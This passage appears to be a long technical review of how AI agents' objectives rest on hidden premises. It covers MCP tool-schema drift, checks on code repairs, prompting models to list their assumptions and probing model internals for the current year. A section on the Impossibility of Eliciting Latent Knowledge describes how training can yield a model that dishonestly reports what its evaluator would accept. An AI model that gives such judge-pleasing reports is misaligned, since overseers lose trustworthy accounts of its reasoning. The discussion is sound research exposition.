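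The new default is safer, but it lets the model request a private repository by leaving the field out. If a server running version 1.3 receives that call, it creates a public repository. Kim and Kang confirmed this in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) with the unmodified releases, using a local program that recorded the requests instead of creating repositories. They call the problem schema-epoch drift. It can happen because an ordinary tools/call request contains a tool name and arguments, but nothing that identifies the schema the model saw or the code that should run.

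An older version can run after a newer one when engineers undo a faulty update or update their servers one at a time. Kim and Kang placed two old and two new GitHub servers behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among servers. Whenever a call written for the new schema reached an old server, the server requested a public repository. Sticky routing, which keeps a client on the same server, eliminated the problem.

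The July 2026 version of MCP has no sessions, so any request can go to any copy of a server, and there is less need for sticky routing. Model Context Protocol (2026) presented this as a practical advantage when it published the release candidate, and it makes large services easier to run. But operators who drop sticky routing will lose the protection it provides during an update.

A tool call's meaning can change while it waits for human approval, so approval doesn't solve the problem. In another test, Kim and Kang gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol an artificial tool with an optional recipient. The model left the recipient out, which the schema defined as a safe choice. While the call waited for permission, the server changed the default and announced the change, but the host kept the arguments the model had written. All 12 of these calls had the new effect. Six control calls, for which the tool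 didn't change or stayed compatible, had the original effect. Two calls under stricter rules stopped without doing anything.

Comparing a tool's old and new schemas won't always reveal a change in its behavior. DBHub, a database server, has a read-only mode, but in version 0.22.2 a certain call could still modify the database. Version 0.22.6 fixed this by rejecting the call. The relevant part of the schema is the same in both versions, so a host that compared only schemas would treat them as interchangeable.

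Several studies suggest that tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) traced the versions of 515 MCP servers and found rewritten descriptions, replaced tools, and arguments that switched between optional and required. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found that 40.6% of servers with several versions in the MCP registry, a public catalogue, had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifier. The registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions, so this figure covers only changes in the fields it tracks.

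The usual defence is pinning, which means recording an exact version and running only that one. *ProbeID* (2026) shows that a pin can fail. It tested 59 tools from real MCP servers and found that 4 behaved differently after 24 hours, beyond their normal variation. When some servers then had to be reinstalled, three more tools changed, even though the researchers installed the same recorded versions. The likely cause was a library that checks inputs, because the servers' shared software kit accepts a range of versions of that library.

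### Tying a call to the code it was written for

Kim and Kang call their remedy formation-consistent dispatch. When the model writes a call, the host saves the tool list the model was given and attaches a signed credential that identifies the version behind it. A gateway between the host and the servers checks the credential and sends the call to that version while it is available. The host can also record one replacement in advance, which can take over only after the original has finished its outstanding work and retired. A version approved later can serve new calls but not the one already waiting.

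Before the host records a replacement, software analyses the replacement's source code to work out what this particular call could do there. The replacement is acceptable only if

actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ permitted effects

where ⊆ means "are all included in". A model that left out "private" under version 1.4 has permission to create only a private repository. Version 1.3 would create a public one, so it isn't an acceptable replacement for that call. It is acceptable for a call that explicitly sets "private" to true.

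Kim and Kang compared four policies on calls that the model had written for version 1.4, after that version had been retired and only version 1.3 was left. Three calls set "private" to true, and three left it out.

| Policy | Completed with "private" set | Completed with "private" omitted | Need new approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the exact version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 |
| Reject the other release for every call | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 |
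| Approve the other release for every call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3, all public | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 |

Pinning was as safe as the new method, but it also blocked the harmless calls. Blanket approval let all six calls through, including the three that would have published a repository intended to be private. The test shows that approving or rejecting a whole release is too crude when only some calls change meaning, but with only six calls to one tool, it can't show how often the new method would help in practice.

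The method requires somebody to write and review rules for analysing each tool's code. Kim and Kang did this for four tools and tested the rules on 32 releases. The rules worked unchanged on 29, while the other three had reorganised their code and needed human review. In a test on three cloud machines, the checks added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call, but with 32 requests running at once, the system completed 62.7% as many requests as an unprotected one.

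The software can check that the predicted effects are within the permitted ones, but it relies on reviewers to confirm that the prediction covers everything the code can do. An operator also has to list the settings and other software the tool depends on. If the operator forgot a library like the one in *ProbeID*, the tool could change without the gateway detecting it.

A simpler precaution is to have the model fill in optional fields, since setting "private" to true produced a private repository in both versions. But this protects only the fields the model knows about, and only if their values mean the same thing everywhere. For example, the refund agent already states the amount, and "40" can still mean €40 or 40 cents. In a test of this approach, 9 of 16 completed calls still ran on a different release from the one whose schema the model had seen.

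### Harmless changes that cause errors

A tool's schema can also change while its behaviour stays the same. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested three such changes: renaming or reordering arguments, altering descriptions (for example, by adding outdated examples with old field names), and adding distractors, which are extra tools with similar descriptions.

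The main tests used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 300 conversations and 200 single requests. The single requests had heavier changes, including three distractors instead of one. The repair method checked each call against the current schema. If the call was invalid, the model received the specific errors and another attempt. If the model hadn't named a tool, it first had to choose one from the list.

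| Result | 300 conversations | 200 single requests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the changes | 71.7% | 58.0% |
| Accuracy after repair | 81.3% | 80.5% |
| Correct calls that the changes broke | 22 | 45 |
| Broken calls that failed the schema check | 20 | 45 |
| Broken calls that the method repaired | 19 | 33 |

The method recovered 86% of the broken calls in the conversations and 73% in the single requests, without breaking any correct calls. It also fixed some calls that had been wrong before the changes. Asking the model again without describing the errors barely helped, and accuracy reached only 72.7% and 61.0%, respectively.

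On the conversations, renaming or reordering arguments lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about two calls in 300. Altering the descriptions lowered it by 1.3 points, and adding a single distractor tool lowered it by 4.7. All three together lowered it by 5.0, so the extra tool accounted for nearly all of the drop. For the refund agent, this would be like adding a tool that issues store credit. issue_refund would be unchanged, but its author had relied on it being the only tool that fitted the words "I want my money back".

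Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed the changes themselves, so the failure rates may not match those in real use. Stronger models may also be less affected. On the single requests, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 84.0%, and the repair raised it to 86.0%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The repair also works better for some models than for others. Llama 4 Scout often left out the tool's name, and the repair recovered only 1 of the 11 calls that the changes had broken.

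In these tests, 65 of the 67 broken calls were visibly invalid, so a simple program could detect them. Under MCP, if an argument has the wrong format or an impossible value, the server should return an error that the model can use to correct its call. The specification's example rejects a departure date in the past and includes the current date in the error message. GitHub's public repository and the 40-cent refund produce no such error.

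Developers can use this difference when they change what an argument means. If the shop switches from euros to cents, it can replace the required field "amount" with a required field called "amount_cents". A call written for the old version will then fail instead of paying the wrong sum, and the error will give the model the information it needs to correct the call. Renaming did little harm in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' tests, which suggests that it is worth doing. It works only for changes that developers know they are making, so it wouldn't have helped with the three tools in *ProbeID*.

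### Repairs that run but give wrong results

An error is useful only if the repair that follows is correct. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models repair programs after an update to software the programs depend on. Some updates cause an explicit error, for instance by removing a function that the program calls. Others change the program's output without raising an error. For example, a priority level may print as "3" instead of "Priority.HIGH", or a sum may become more accurate and no longer match the totals in an old ledger. The paper cites Kraishan's finding that agents notice plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

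The researchers built 73 tasks from documented changes to Python, Node.js and SQLite. In the main experiments, each repair combined code fragments from a fixed menu, so the researchers could run every possible repair. They counted a repair as wrong if it failed on hidden inputs. They then asked how many wrong repairs would pass a release check, the tests a company runs before putting a program into use.

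A check that used only typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. When the researchers added one edge input, which they wrote from the release note to test the documented change, the check accepted only 6.5%. It rejected 1.0% of the correct repairs either way.

Whether a test catches an error in the refund tool can depend on the amount tested. Suppose a model repairs the shop's software by multiplying each amount in euros by 100 and dropping any fraction. A test with €40 gives 4,000 cents and passes. A test with €19.99 would fail, because ordinary computer arithmetic makes 19.99 × 100 slightly less than 1,999, so the refund comes out one cent short.

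With typical inputs, the check accepted 57.1% of wrong repairs after quiet changes and 29.7% after loud ones. The edge input reduced these shares to 8.0% and 5.3%. Loud changes were safer, but they could still lead to silent failures. A removed function raises an error, but once a model replaces it with something similar, the program may run without errors and return the wrong result.

The 41.0% figure depends on which wrong repairs are offered as options. It fell to 27.8% when more were offered, because typical inputs exposed most of the added mistakes. The researchers also added wrong repairs that matched the old program on typical inputs. On average, 16.8% of these still passed with the edge input, though the models rarely chose them.

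In another experiment, three models wrote whole programs instead of choosing fragments. The table covers only wrong programs that ran without errors on a typical input.

| Model | Wrong programs | Accepted with typical inputs | Accepted with the edge input |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 65 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6-luna made the fewest mistakes, but they were the hardest to catch. Of all its attempts, 8.2% produced a wrong program that passed with typical inputs, and 5.8% produced one that also passed with the edge input. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion about stronger models, but it suggests that a check designed around weaker models' mistakes may miss many of the mistakes stronger models still make.

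Someone also has to think of the edge input. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-luna to write up to three edge inputs for each task from the release note, the requirement and a typical example, without seeing the program it would test. Its inputs were nearly as effective as the researchers' own, and the check accepted only 7.0% of wrong repairs from the original menu. But the model also had to say for which inputs the old program's output was still right. When the researchers kept only those inputs, the check accepted 15.7% of the wrong repairs, because the model had tended to reject the inputs that exposed the change, mistakenly treating the old output as no longer correct.

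## Asking a model to list the premises

Engineers who review a whole objective can ask a language model to name the facts the objective depends on, and then check the answers. They have no release note describing what has changed, as GPT-5.6-luna had when it wrote edge inputs for program repairs, because nobody knows yet which of those facts will fail.

### From an objective to a checked list

The procedure has six steps:

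1. Give the model the whole objective (reward function, system prompt and tool schemas), the intended goal, and a description of the deployment world.
2. Ask what must be true for pursuit of the objective to serve that goal.
3. For each item, ask what would go wrong if it were false and everything else stayed the same.
4. Merge items that describe the same fact.
5. Rank the items by the chance that each is false multiplied by the damage if it is.
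6. Check the highest-ranked items against evidence, such as the courier's records, the payment code or a sample of old tickets.

Step 3 turns the test for load-bearing premises into a question. If the model can't describe a plausible failure, the premise probably isn't load-bearing.

Given the refund agent's limit of 30 days from delivery, the rest of its prompt and its tools, a model might produce these three items:

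| Item | Failure if it were false | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded delivery date is the day the customer got the parcel | The courier records delivery at a pickup point, the customer collects 12 days later, and she has 18 days left instead of 30 | Useful, and easy to check with the courier |
| The payment company is accepting requests | Nobody gets a refund | Trivial, because the shop would notice within the hour |
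| Customers write in English | The agent misunderstands their claims | False, because the objective doesn't depend on it |

The last item misdescribes the objective, as the case of the Polish customers showed. The pickup-point item may turn out to be wrong about the world, which would make it valuable.

### How many premises a model finds

A list of premises can be judged by its precision, the share of its items that are real premises, and its recall, the share of the real premises that it includes. *HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) measured both on software requirements. It defines a requirement's hidden assumptions as everything a competent architect must take to be true to implement it correctly, except what the requirement states. Its dataset has 312 requirements with 847 such assumptions.

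Their system first uses a small language model's attention pattern to flag words in a requirement as unclear. It then asks a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to give the assumption behind each word, the risk if that assumption is wrong, and a question for a human analyst.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary of vague words | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 with a plain request | 0.63 | 0.61 |
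| Flagged words and a plain request | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Flagged words and three worked examples | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Flagged words and examples with written-out reasoning | 0.81 | 0.78 |

At these rates, if an objective had 50 hidden premises, a plain request would find about 30 of them and add 18 items that don't belong. The full system would find 39 and add 9. Most of the improvement came from the examples, which any engineer could put in a prompt.

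These figures are probably weak evidence about premises like the delivery date, because most of the published examples concern a vague word and a missing threshold. "Quickly", for instance, becomes a response time in milliseconds, which is a decision for the customer rather than a fact about the world. The system also ties each assumption to a word, so, like negation, it could miss the premise about delivery times in the shop's original refund rule. Some output is trivial. For the word "reports", the stated risk was that the system "may not provide the required reports".

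The scoring also has weaknesses. An item counted as correct if enough of its wording matched a reference item, so an answer with the wrong number could pass. Singh and colleagues call the reference annotations manual in their introduction, but when they describe the dataset, they say a language model wrote them. If a model did write them, recall measures how often one model agrees with another, and premises that both missed don't lower it.

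A test with known answers avoids that problem. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, built 500 planning puzzles in which a person with false beliefs about the starting situation gives a robot a task. In their everyday example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay her rent. She expects a credit card payment at the end of the month, but the chatbot pays immediately from her current account and triggers overdraft fees. They call a stated goal misaligned if some sequence of actions achieves everything the person stated but not everything she wanted.

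In each puzzle, the researchers removed between one and five of the person's goals from the robot's instructions. The language model received the remaining goals, the robot's true situation, the situation the person imagined, and her plan, which worked only in the world she imagined. It then had to name all her goals. Qwen3.5-27B generally did best:

| Type of puzzle | Hidden goals found | Complete lists with nothing added |
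|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 75% | 56% |
| Driverlog | 66% | 45% |
| Satellite | 55% | 15% |
| Childsnack | 52% | 25% |
| Blocksworld | 44% | 27% |

A model can find more than half of the hidden items on average but still rarely produce a complete list. The wording of the request also affected the results. A slightly different prompt reduced one model's share of complete lists on the Satellite puzzles from 15% to 7%. Another model, Gemma-4-26B, added goals the person didn't have in 22% of its Rovers answers with one prompt and 39% with the other.

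None of the models asked a question unless the researchers told them to. When they asked a simulated person about her goals, their results improved greatly on some types of puzzle. All the models were fairly small, so stronger ones may do better. But the puzzles were easier than a real review in one respect, because every hidden goal was somewhere in the final situation that the person's plan would produce, while the premises an engineer might have to list are not limited in this way.

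Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, found that training can improve a model's questions. They hid part of the instructions for professional writing tasks and rewarded a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, whenever a simulated user needed a hidden sentence to answer its question. After up to five questions, another model wrote the document. The documents met 65% of the items on a checklist, compared with 50% when the untrained model asked the questions. Training on sample conversations instead lowered the score to 46%. The researchers must already know what is missing, so the model learns to find the kinds of gaps they thought to create.

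### Whether a model can rank them

A long list is of little use unless the serious items come first. Car makers rank hazards in a similar way under the safety standard ISO 26262. Engineers describe what could happen if a part malfunctions, then rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. A fixed table converts the three ratings into a risk level, which determines how strict the safety requirements must be.

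Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on this work in *SAFARI*, using 3,000 cases from industrial projects. All the cases concern one malfunction, a car producing drive force that nobody asked for, in different traffic situations. The best model scored only 0.261 out of 1 for the final risk level, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally.

Asking models to write out their reasoning made the ranking worse. They put 41.0% of risky cases in the lowest category, which calls for no special safety measures, up from 14.9%. In a review of premises, such errors would push serious items to the bottom of the list. Written-out reasoning had helped Singh and colleagues find assumptions, so a prompt that helps a model find premises may not help it rank them.

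Wu and colleagues conclude that models often describe hazards plausibly but classify them badly. The descriptions had problems too. Models were nearly perfect at naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.200 out of 1 for explaining how the malfunction would lead to a dangerous event in the given situation. They often left out a critical detail of the situation, even though it was in the prompt. Every case specified the malfunction, so the test doesn't show whether a model would have thought of it on its own.

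A model's own estimate of what matters can also mislead. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, studied requests that take an unspoken need for granted. Someone who asks "Where is Lin Wei?" may want to know whether she is free to talk. Before answering, their agent guesses this need and scores from 0 to 1 how far it differs from the literal question. A higher score lets the agent look up more facts, to a maximum of five.

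On 100 such requests, making the guess increased the agent's coverage of unspoken needs by 0.07 compared with skipping it. The score was useful for deciding when to look something up, but it was a poor predictor of how much the facts would help (correlation −0.33). The agent did even better when it kept only the limit on lookups and ignored the model's suggestions about which facts to look up. This suggests that engineers should treat a model's ranking as provisional and also read the items it puts last.

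### Listing a premise and acting on it

An agent also has to think of the relevant facts while it works, without being asked to list them. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested this with 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. In one, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast with one earbud. Besides connecting the AirPods, the agent has to combine the left and right channels, centre the balance (which the user had set far to one side), and restart the podcast, because changing the channel setting pauses it.

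Each scenario is a text file that describes the apps, their settings and the rules that link them. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone by following this file. The agent sees the request and the available actions but not the rules. It can't ask the user anything, but it can find the facts it needs by inspecting settings. Another model then checks the result against typically three to five criteria, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them.

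GPT-5.2-pro did best of the 16 models, passing 48.3% of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5%, Gemini 3 Pro 38.5% and the best open model, a version of DeepSeek V3, 27.3%. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5 passed 44.9%, but its successor GPT-5.1 passed only 20.5%. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the criteria on average, so many of its failures came from one or two missed requirements.

The pass rates don't show how often agents fail at everyday requests, because the researchers revised scenarios until a leading model failed and kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The pattern of failures is more informative. In 156 partly successful attempts, agents often acted without looking for relevant facts, turned on a main feature but not the settings it depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether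 the change should be temporary. A model that made these mistakes might have named the missing fact if asked what the task depended on.

One planning method builds that question into the agent. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, noticed that when a language model chooses an action, its written reasoning contains scattered guesses about things it can't see. Their method, called PCE, collects these guesses and weighs them in three stages:

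1. A planner considers the available actions and writes out its reasoning.
2. A composer extracts the assumptions from that reasoning and arranges them in a tree. Each assumption splits into a true and a false branch, up to three levels deep, and each branch ends in an action.
3. An evaluator scores each complete branch and picks the action with the highest score.

The score is

U = L · G − λC

where L is the estimated probability that the branch's assumptions are true, G is how much the action would then advance the goal, C is its cost in movement or messages, and λ sets how much costs matter.

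Suppose an agent is looking for a cupcake and λ is set to 1. On one branch, there is food in the living room. The agent gives this a probability of 0.6, and going to look has a gain of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1, so the branch scores 0.20. On the other branch, the living room has no food but a partner, Bob, knows where the cupcake is. The agent gives this a probability of 0.3, and asking him has a gain of 0.9 and a cost of 0.05, so the branch scores 0.22. The second score is higher, so the agent messages Bob.

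Seo and colleagues compared PCE with four other planners on two simulated household benchmarks, in which pairs of agents see only part of a house. C-WAH counts the steps the agents need to finish a set of chores, and TDW-MAT measures the share of ten objects that they deliver in time.

| Language model | C-WAH steps, PCE | C-WAH steps, best rival | TDW-MAT delivered, PCE | TDW-MAT delivered, best rival |
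|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 42.8 | 46.8 | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 49.6 | 53.9 | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.2 | 62.6 | 70.8% | 67.5% |

The gains are consistent but modest, and all three models are small. On C-WAH with GPT-4o mini, removing the composer raised the number of steps to 46.8, and removing the evaluator raised it to 47.3. Removing the planner raised it the most, to 56.5. The model then had to build the tree directly from a description of the situation, and it often produced incoherent or repetitive branches. This is a reason for someone reviewing an objective to ask what a particular plan depends on, for example "refuse this claim because it is 31 days old", as well as what the whole objective depends on.

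PCE deals with agents' assumptions about where things are, which they can check by opening a cupboard, rather than with hidden premises in an objective. Its score also gives an action zero gain if its assumptions are false, which leaves out any harm the action would then do. That is reasonable when the worst result is a wasted trip to the living room. In a review of the refund agent, a 2% chance of paying €4,000 by mistake matters more than a 30% chance of wasting a minute, so the ranking needs a term for harm.

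### No natural end, and shared blind spots

However good a model is, it can always add another premise to its list, such as that the courier's clock is right. It stops because of its training or a length limit, not because it has run out of premises, so a reader can't tell from a list of 20 whether the objective has 20 premises or 200.

Asking the model for the list twice gives a rough estimate of how many premises are still missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If two lists have 20 correct items each and share 16, the same arithmetic gives a total of 20 × 20 / 16 = 25 premises, and the two lists together contain 24 of them. But the calculation assumes that the lists are independent and that every premise is equally easy to find. Two lists from the same model aren't independent, because they will share the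 obvious items and miss the same obscure ones. The estimate will therefore be too low, and reviewers will be too confident that they have found nearly everything.

The model can also miss the same premises the engineers missed. It was trained on what people wrote, and people seldom write down what everyone around them takes for granted. Its list also depends on how the engineers describe the shop. The training data may well include the fact that sofas take weeks to arrive, but that won't help if the description mentions only lamps. Engineers who forgot about sofas when they wrote the prompt will probably forget them again when they ask for the list.

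Records written for other purposes can partly correct this, so the shop could give the model its full catalogue, courier contracts and a random sample of complaints. Asking a different company's model may also help, though models trained on similar text are likely to share some gaps. Neither remedy can show that the list is complete, even if it adds items.

### What a judge would accept

So far the model has analyzed somebody else's objective and made only honest mistakes. The shop might also ask the refund agent itself which premises it relies on, or train a model to produce lists that the shop's engineers approve. In either case, the model may report what a judge would accept instead of what it has worked out. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves two theorems about this problem.

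As in the paper's example about code, an evaluator rewards the agent's answers when they match the evaluator's best guess. An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable, so an honest answer can be wrong. An "evaluation simulator" is an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator believes. An agent is robustly capable if it acts optimally for its reward no matter how the facts in the environment change.

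In the pickup-point item from the list, the shop trains a model on the question "Did the customer have the parcel by the recorded delivery date?" The graders see only the courier's date. Most parcels go straight to people's doors, so the graders' best guess is always yes. The model's input also includes where each parcel went. For parcels left at a pickup point, the model's best estimate is no, but it is rewarded only for answering yes.

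According to Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best prediction of the evaluator's verdict, given what the agent can see, differs from its best guess at the truth. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, because the agent can't predict them. The theorem holds for almost all environments with one decision and one reward, provided that the best way to answer depends on the facts of the environment and the answer doesn't change anything else that affects the reward.

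Suppose the shop avoids the problem by training only on parcels delivered to people's doors, so that the graders are always right. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator then give the same answers and both earn full marks, so the shop can't distinguish them by their rewards. If the shop later starts using pickup points, the honest agent will answer no where the simulator answers yes.

Theorem 5.2 covers this situation. The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but would make some on at least one other distribution. The training strategy is also indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any agent that performs optimally in training. Under these conditions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof applies Lemma 1, a more general result about goals that training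 can't distinguish.

Theorem 5.1 guarantees dishonesty, whereas Theorem 5.2 shows only that it is possible and gives no probability. A training method might produce honest agents nearly every time and still be consistent with Theorem 5.2, so the "impossibility" in the title means that it is impossible to be certain of honesty.

The theorem also assumes indifference, a condition that holds for strategies that evaluate an agent only by its behaviour in training, because the two kinds of agent behave identically there. If developers had good reason to think that their method favours honest agents, perhaps because honest reporting is easier to learn, the strategy would no longer be indifferent and the theorem wouldn't apply. The theorem also wouldn't apply if part of the feedback came from inside the model, for example from its activations, the numbers its network computes while it works. The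 paper suggests feedback from interpretability as future work but doesn't show that it would succeed.

Another limit of the theorems is that they apply most directly to the model's answers about whether each listed premise is true, not to its choice of which premises to list. They concern questions about the value of a known variable, such as whether a customer had a parcel by a certain date, and they assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. The paper leaves aside questions about how facts cause one another. "What does your behaviour depend on?" is closer to a causal question, and the engineers may have no variable for the right answer.

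The shop can check many of the listed premises without relying on the model's honesty. To check the premise about delivery dates, an employee can compare the courier's dates with the collection times for a hundred parcels. If a premise is about the agent's own behaviour, the engineers can change the relevant fact in a test environment and see whether the agent acts differently. Neither check helps with premises that the model left out.

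## Finding premises in a model's internals

Researchers can also look for premises inside the network, which doesn't rely on the model to report them honestly. In principle, this could reveal a premise that nobody had listed. So far it has found few premises about the world, and the best-studied example is the current year.

### What would count as a finding

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of activations, usually a few thousand numbers, which later layers use and modify. If the model relies on a fact, some pattern in those numbers may represent it.

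The first step is to show that the pattern exists. Suppose the shop's engineers collect some orders that went to people's homes and others that went to pickup points. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input, to tell the two apart. If the probe works on new orders, the activations contain the information. This doesn't show that the model uses it, because activations contain a lot of information that has no effect on the answer.

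So the engineers also need to intervene. They could replace the home-delivery pattern with the pickup pattern, leave everything else unchanged and predict that the agent will now ask when the customer collected the parcel. If it does, the pattern affects what the agent asks, but if it doesn't, the agent either ignores the fact or gets it from somewhere else.

Even this would only show how the agent handles a fact stated in its input. To find a hidden premise, researchers would need a case where the input leaves the fact out, such as when a model has to choose a verb tense without being told the date.

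### Two ways to ask for the year

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used tense in this way in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They gave a model a fragment such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of a past verb ("was" or "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are" or "will"). They took the model's implied current year to be the first year for which present and future verbs were more likely than past ones. Across 13 base models, which have learned only to predict text, this year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years.

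In the other task, models had to state the year directly, in response to ten prompts such as "Write a story about the current year, starting with the current year." Base models gave scattered answers. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the two OLMo2 models in the study always answered 2023, the year their training data ended. Their grammar implied 2023 or 2024. Anyone who saw only the outputs would reasonably conclude that each model had one idea of the date.

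To see what happens inside, the researchers used interchange interventions, which swap part of one run's activations into another:

1. Run the model on "In 1960, there" and save the activations at the end of the year.
2. Run it on "In 2090, there", where it would normally predict a present or future verb.
3. During the second run, replace one component of the activations with the saved one.
4. Check whether the model now predicts a past verb.

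A search for the component that made these swaps work, using years from 1000 to 4000, found a one-dimensional feature in layers 4 to 22 of OLMo2-7B. Position along a single line, in a space with thousands of dimensions, was enough to control the tense. The search found nothing similar in an untrained network, and a randomly chosen line in the trained network didn't control the tense.

The feature represents the year mentioned in the sentence, not the current year, so the swap makes the model treat 2090 as if it were 1960. The premise about the present lies in how later layers convert the mentioned year into a tense, with a switch at around 2024. Researchers can infer the premise from where the switch happens, but they haven't found a number that an engineer could read or reset. In early layers, the feature also isn't specific to years, since the swaps worked more than 90% of the time with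 four-digit numbers that weren't dates.

Van Adrichem and colleagues found no consistent mechanism for answering the direct question. They disabled parts of the network and measured how much the answer changed. The parts that mattered for "What is the current year?" differed from those for "Current year:", and the first token often had the most influence even when it had nothing to do with time.

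### Telling the model a different year

The researchers then tried to change both years by putting "The current year is" and a target year in the system prompt, using each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. When asked for the year, a version of OLMo2-1B trained on such prompts gave the target 94.6% of the time. But the year implied by its grammar matched the target only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

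They also tried fine-tuning the model on text with every year shifted, and editing its weights directly. The table shows the results for two of the targets.

| Method | Target 1988: stated year | Target 1988: year implied by grammar | Target 2041: stated year | Target 2041: year implied by grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 1988 | 2022 | 2041 | 2024 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 1988 | 2020 | 2041 | 2040 |
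| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | 1988 | 2023 | 2041 | 2020 |
| Weight edit aimed at the grammar | 2023 | 1988 | 2023 | 2041 |

Fine-tuning moved the grammar exactly to the target for only one of eight years, though it came close for 2041. Each weight edit changed the year it was aimed at and barely changed the other.

The 94.6% and 1.7% figures describe one small model, and results for the others varied a lot. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both stated the target year every time, but Qwen3.5-27B's grammar matched that year in 53.3% of cases, the highest share of any model, and Qwen3.5-9B's in only 1.1%. All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the gap in those.

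They do show that stating a fact in a prompt need not replace the premise a model learned in training. Suppose the refund agent's prompt gives the date as 4 December 2026. The agent might give the right date when an engineer asks for it but still write to a customer that her sofa "will arrive in October 2026", so the engineer's check would miss the problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test whether practical decisions, such as counting 30 days from delivery, follow the stated year or the implied one. I expect the count to follow the date in the prompt, since the agent has to read a date to do the sum, but this needs checking. Gemini 3 showed a similar split when it gave sensible answers about 2026 while its reasoning treated the news as a simulation, though there is no evidence that the cause was the same.

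### When a stated year does work

In other tasks, a year in the prompt strongly affects the answer. "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should end with Real Madrid, and the same sentence with 2020 should end with Juventus. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) traced how four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters use the year to recall the right fact.

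The researchers blocked particular tokens from receiving information directly from the year, which lowered the probability of the right answer. They found that information about the year travels by two routes. In the early and middle layers, it moves to the player's name. From the middle layers onwards, it also moves directly to the last token of the prompt. The model uses both routes for most questions. When the researchers copied the name's activations from a run with one year into a run with another, the model moved towards the first year's answer and away from the second's, while answers for other years barely changed.

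They also tested whether the year works as the same adjustment for every subject. An adjustment estimated from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The model had mostly combined the year with what it knew about the particular player, so an engineer looking for a single "it is 2010" setting would miss most of what the year does.

Niwa and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly when asked about at least two years with different correct answers. Their results therefore explain how a stated year leads a model to the right answer, but don't measure how often it does. The models were also selecting among facts they had already stored, whereas a refund agent whose prompt mentions a courier founded last month has no stored facts about that courier.

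### Information that the model doesn't use

One premise that matters to any designer is that what the model learned in training is still true. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on six models to distinguish facts that had changed since a model's training from facts that hadn't. For instance, when asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 names Thomas Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique.

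The probes scored between 0.83 and 0.95. The score is the chance that a probe rates a changed fact above an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. Existing methods based on the model's confidence or correctness averaged at most 0.57. An earlier version of the probes scored higher because changed facts mostly came up in questions about recent years, so a probe could do well by detecting the year in the question. Restricting the test to years after each model's training lowered the scores by an average of 0.07 and changed the best layer to read from in five of the six models.

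Removing the pattern changed none of 300 answers from Llama 2 and fewer than 10% of those from two other models. Adding a large amount of it did make outdated answers less likely, so the network can respond to the pattern but normally doesn't. An engineer could still use the probe to trigger a web search, but the probe's success doesn't show that the model adjusts its answers when its information may be missing or outdated.

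It is also unclear what the probe detects, because a model can't have learned about changes that happened after its training. Elbadry and colleagues conclude from their interventions that the pattern reflects how strongly several possible holders of a post compete in the model's memory. Posts that changed holders often in the past may be more likely to have changed again. The probe was trained on examples labeled "out of date", but it may have learned something that only correlates with that label.

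### Sparse autoencoders in reward models

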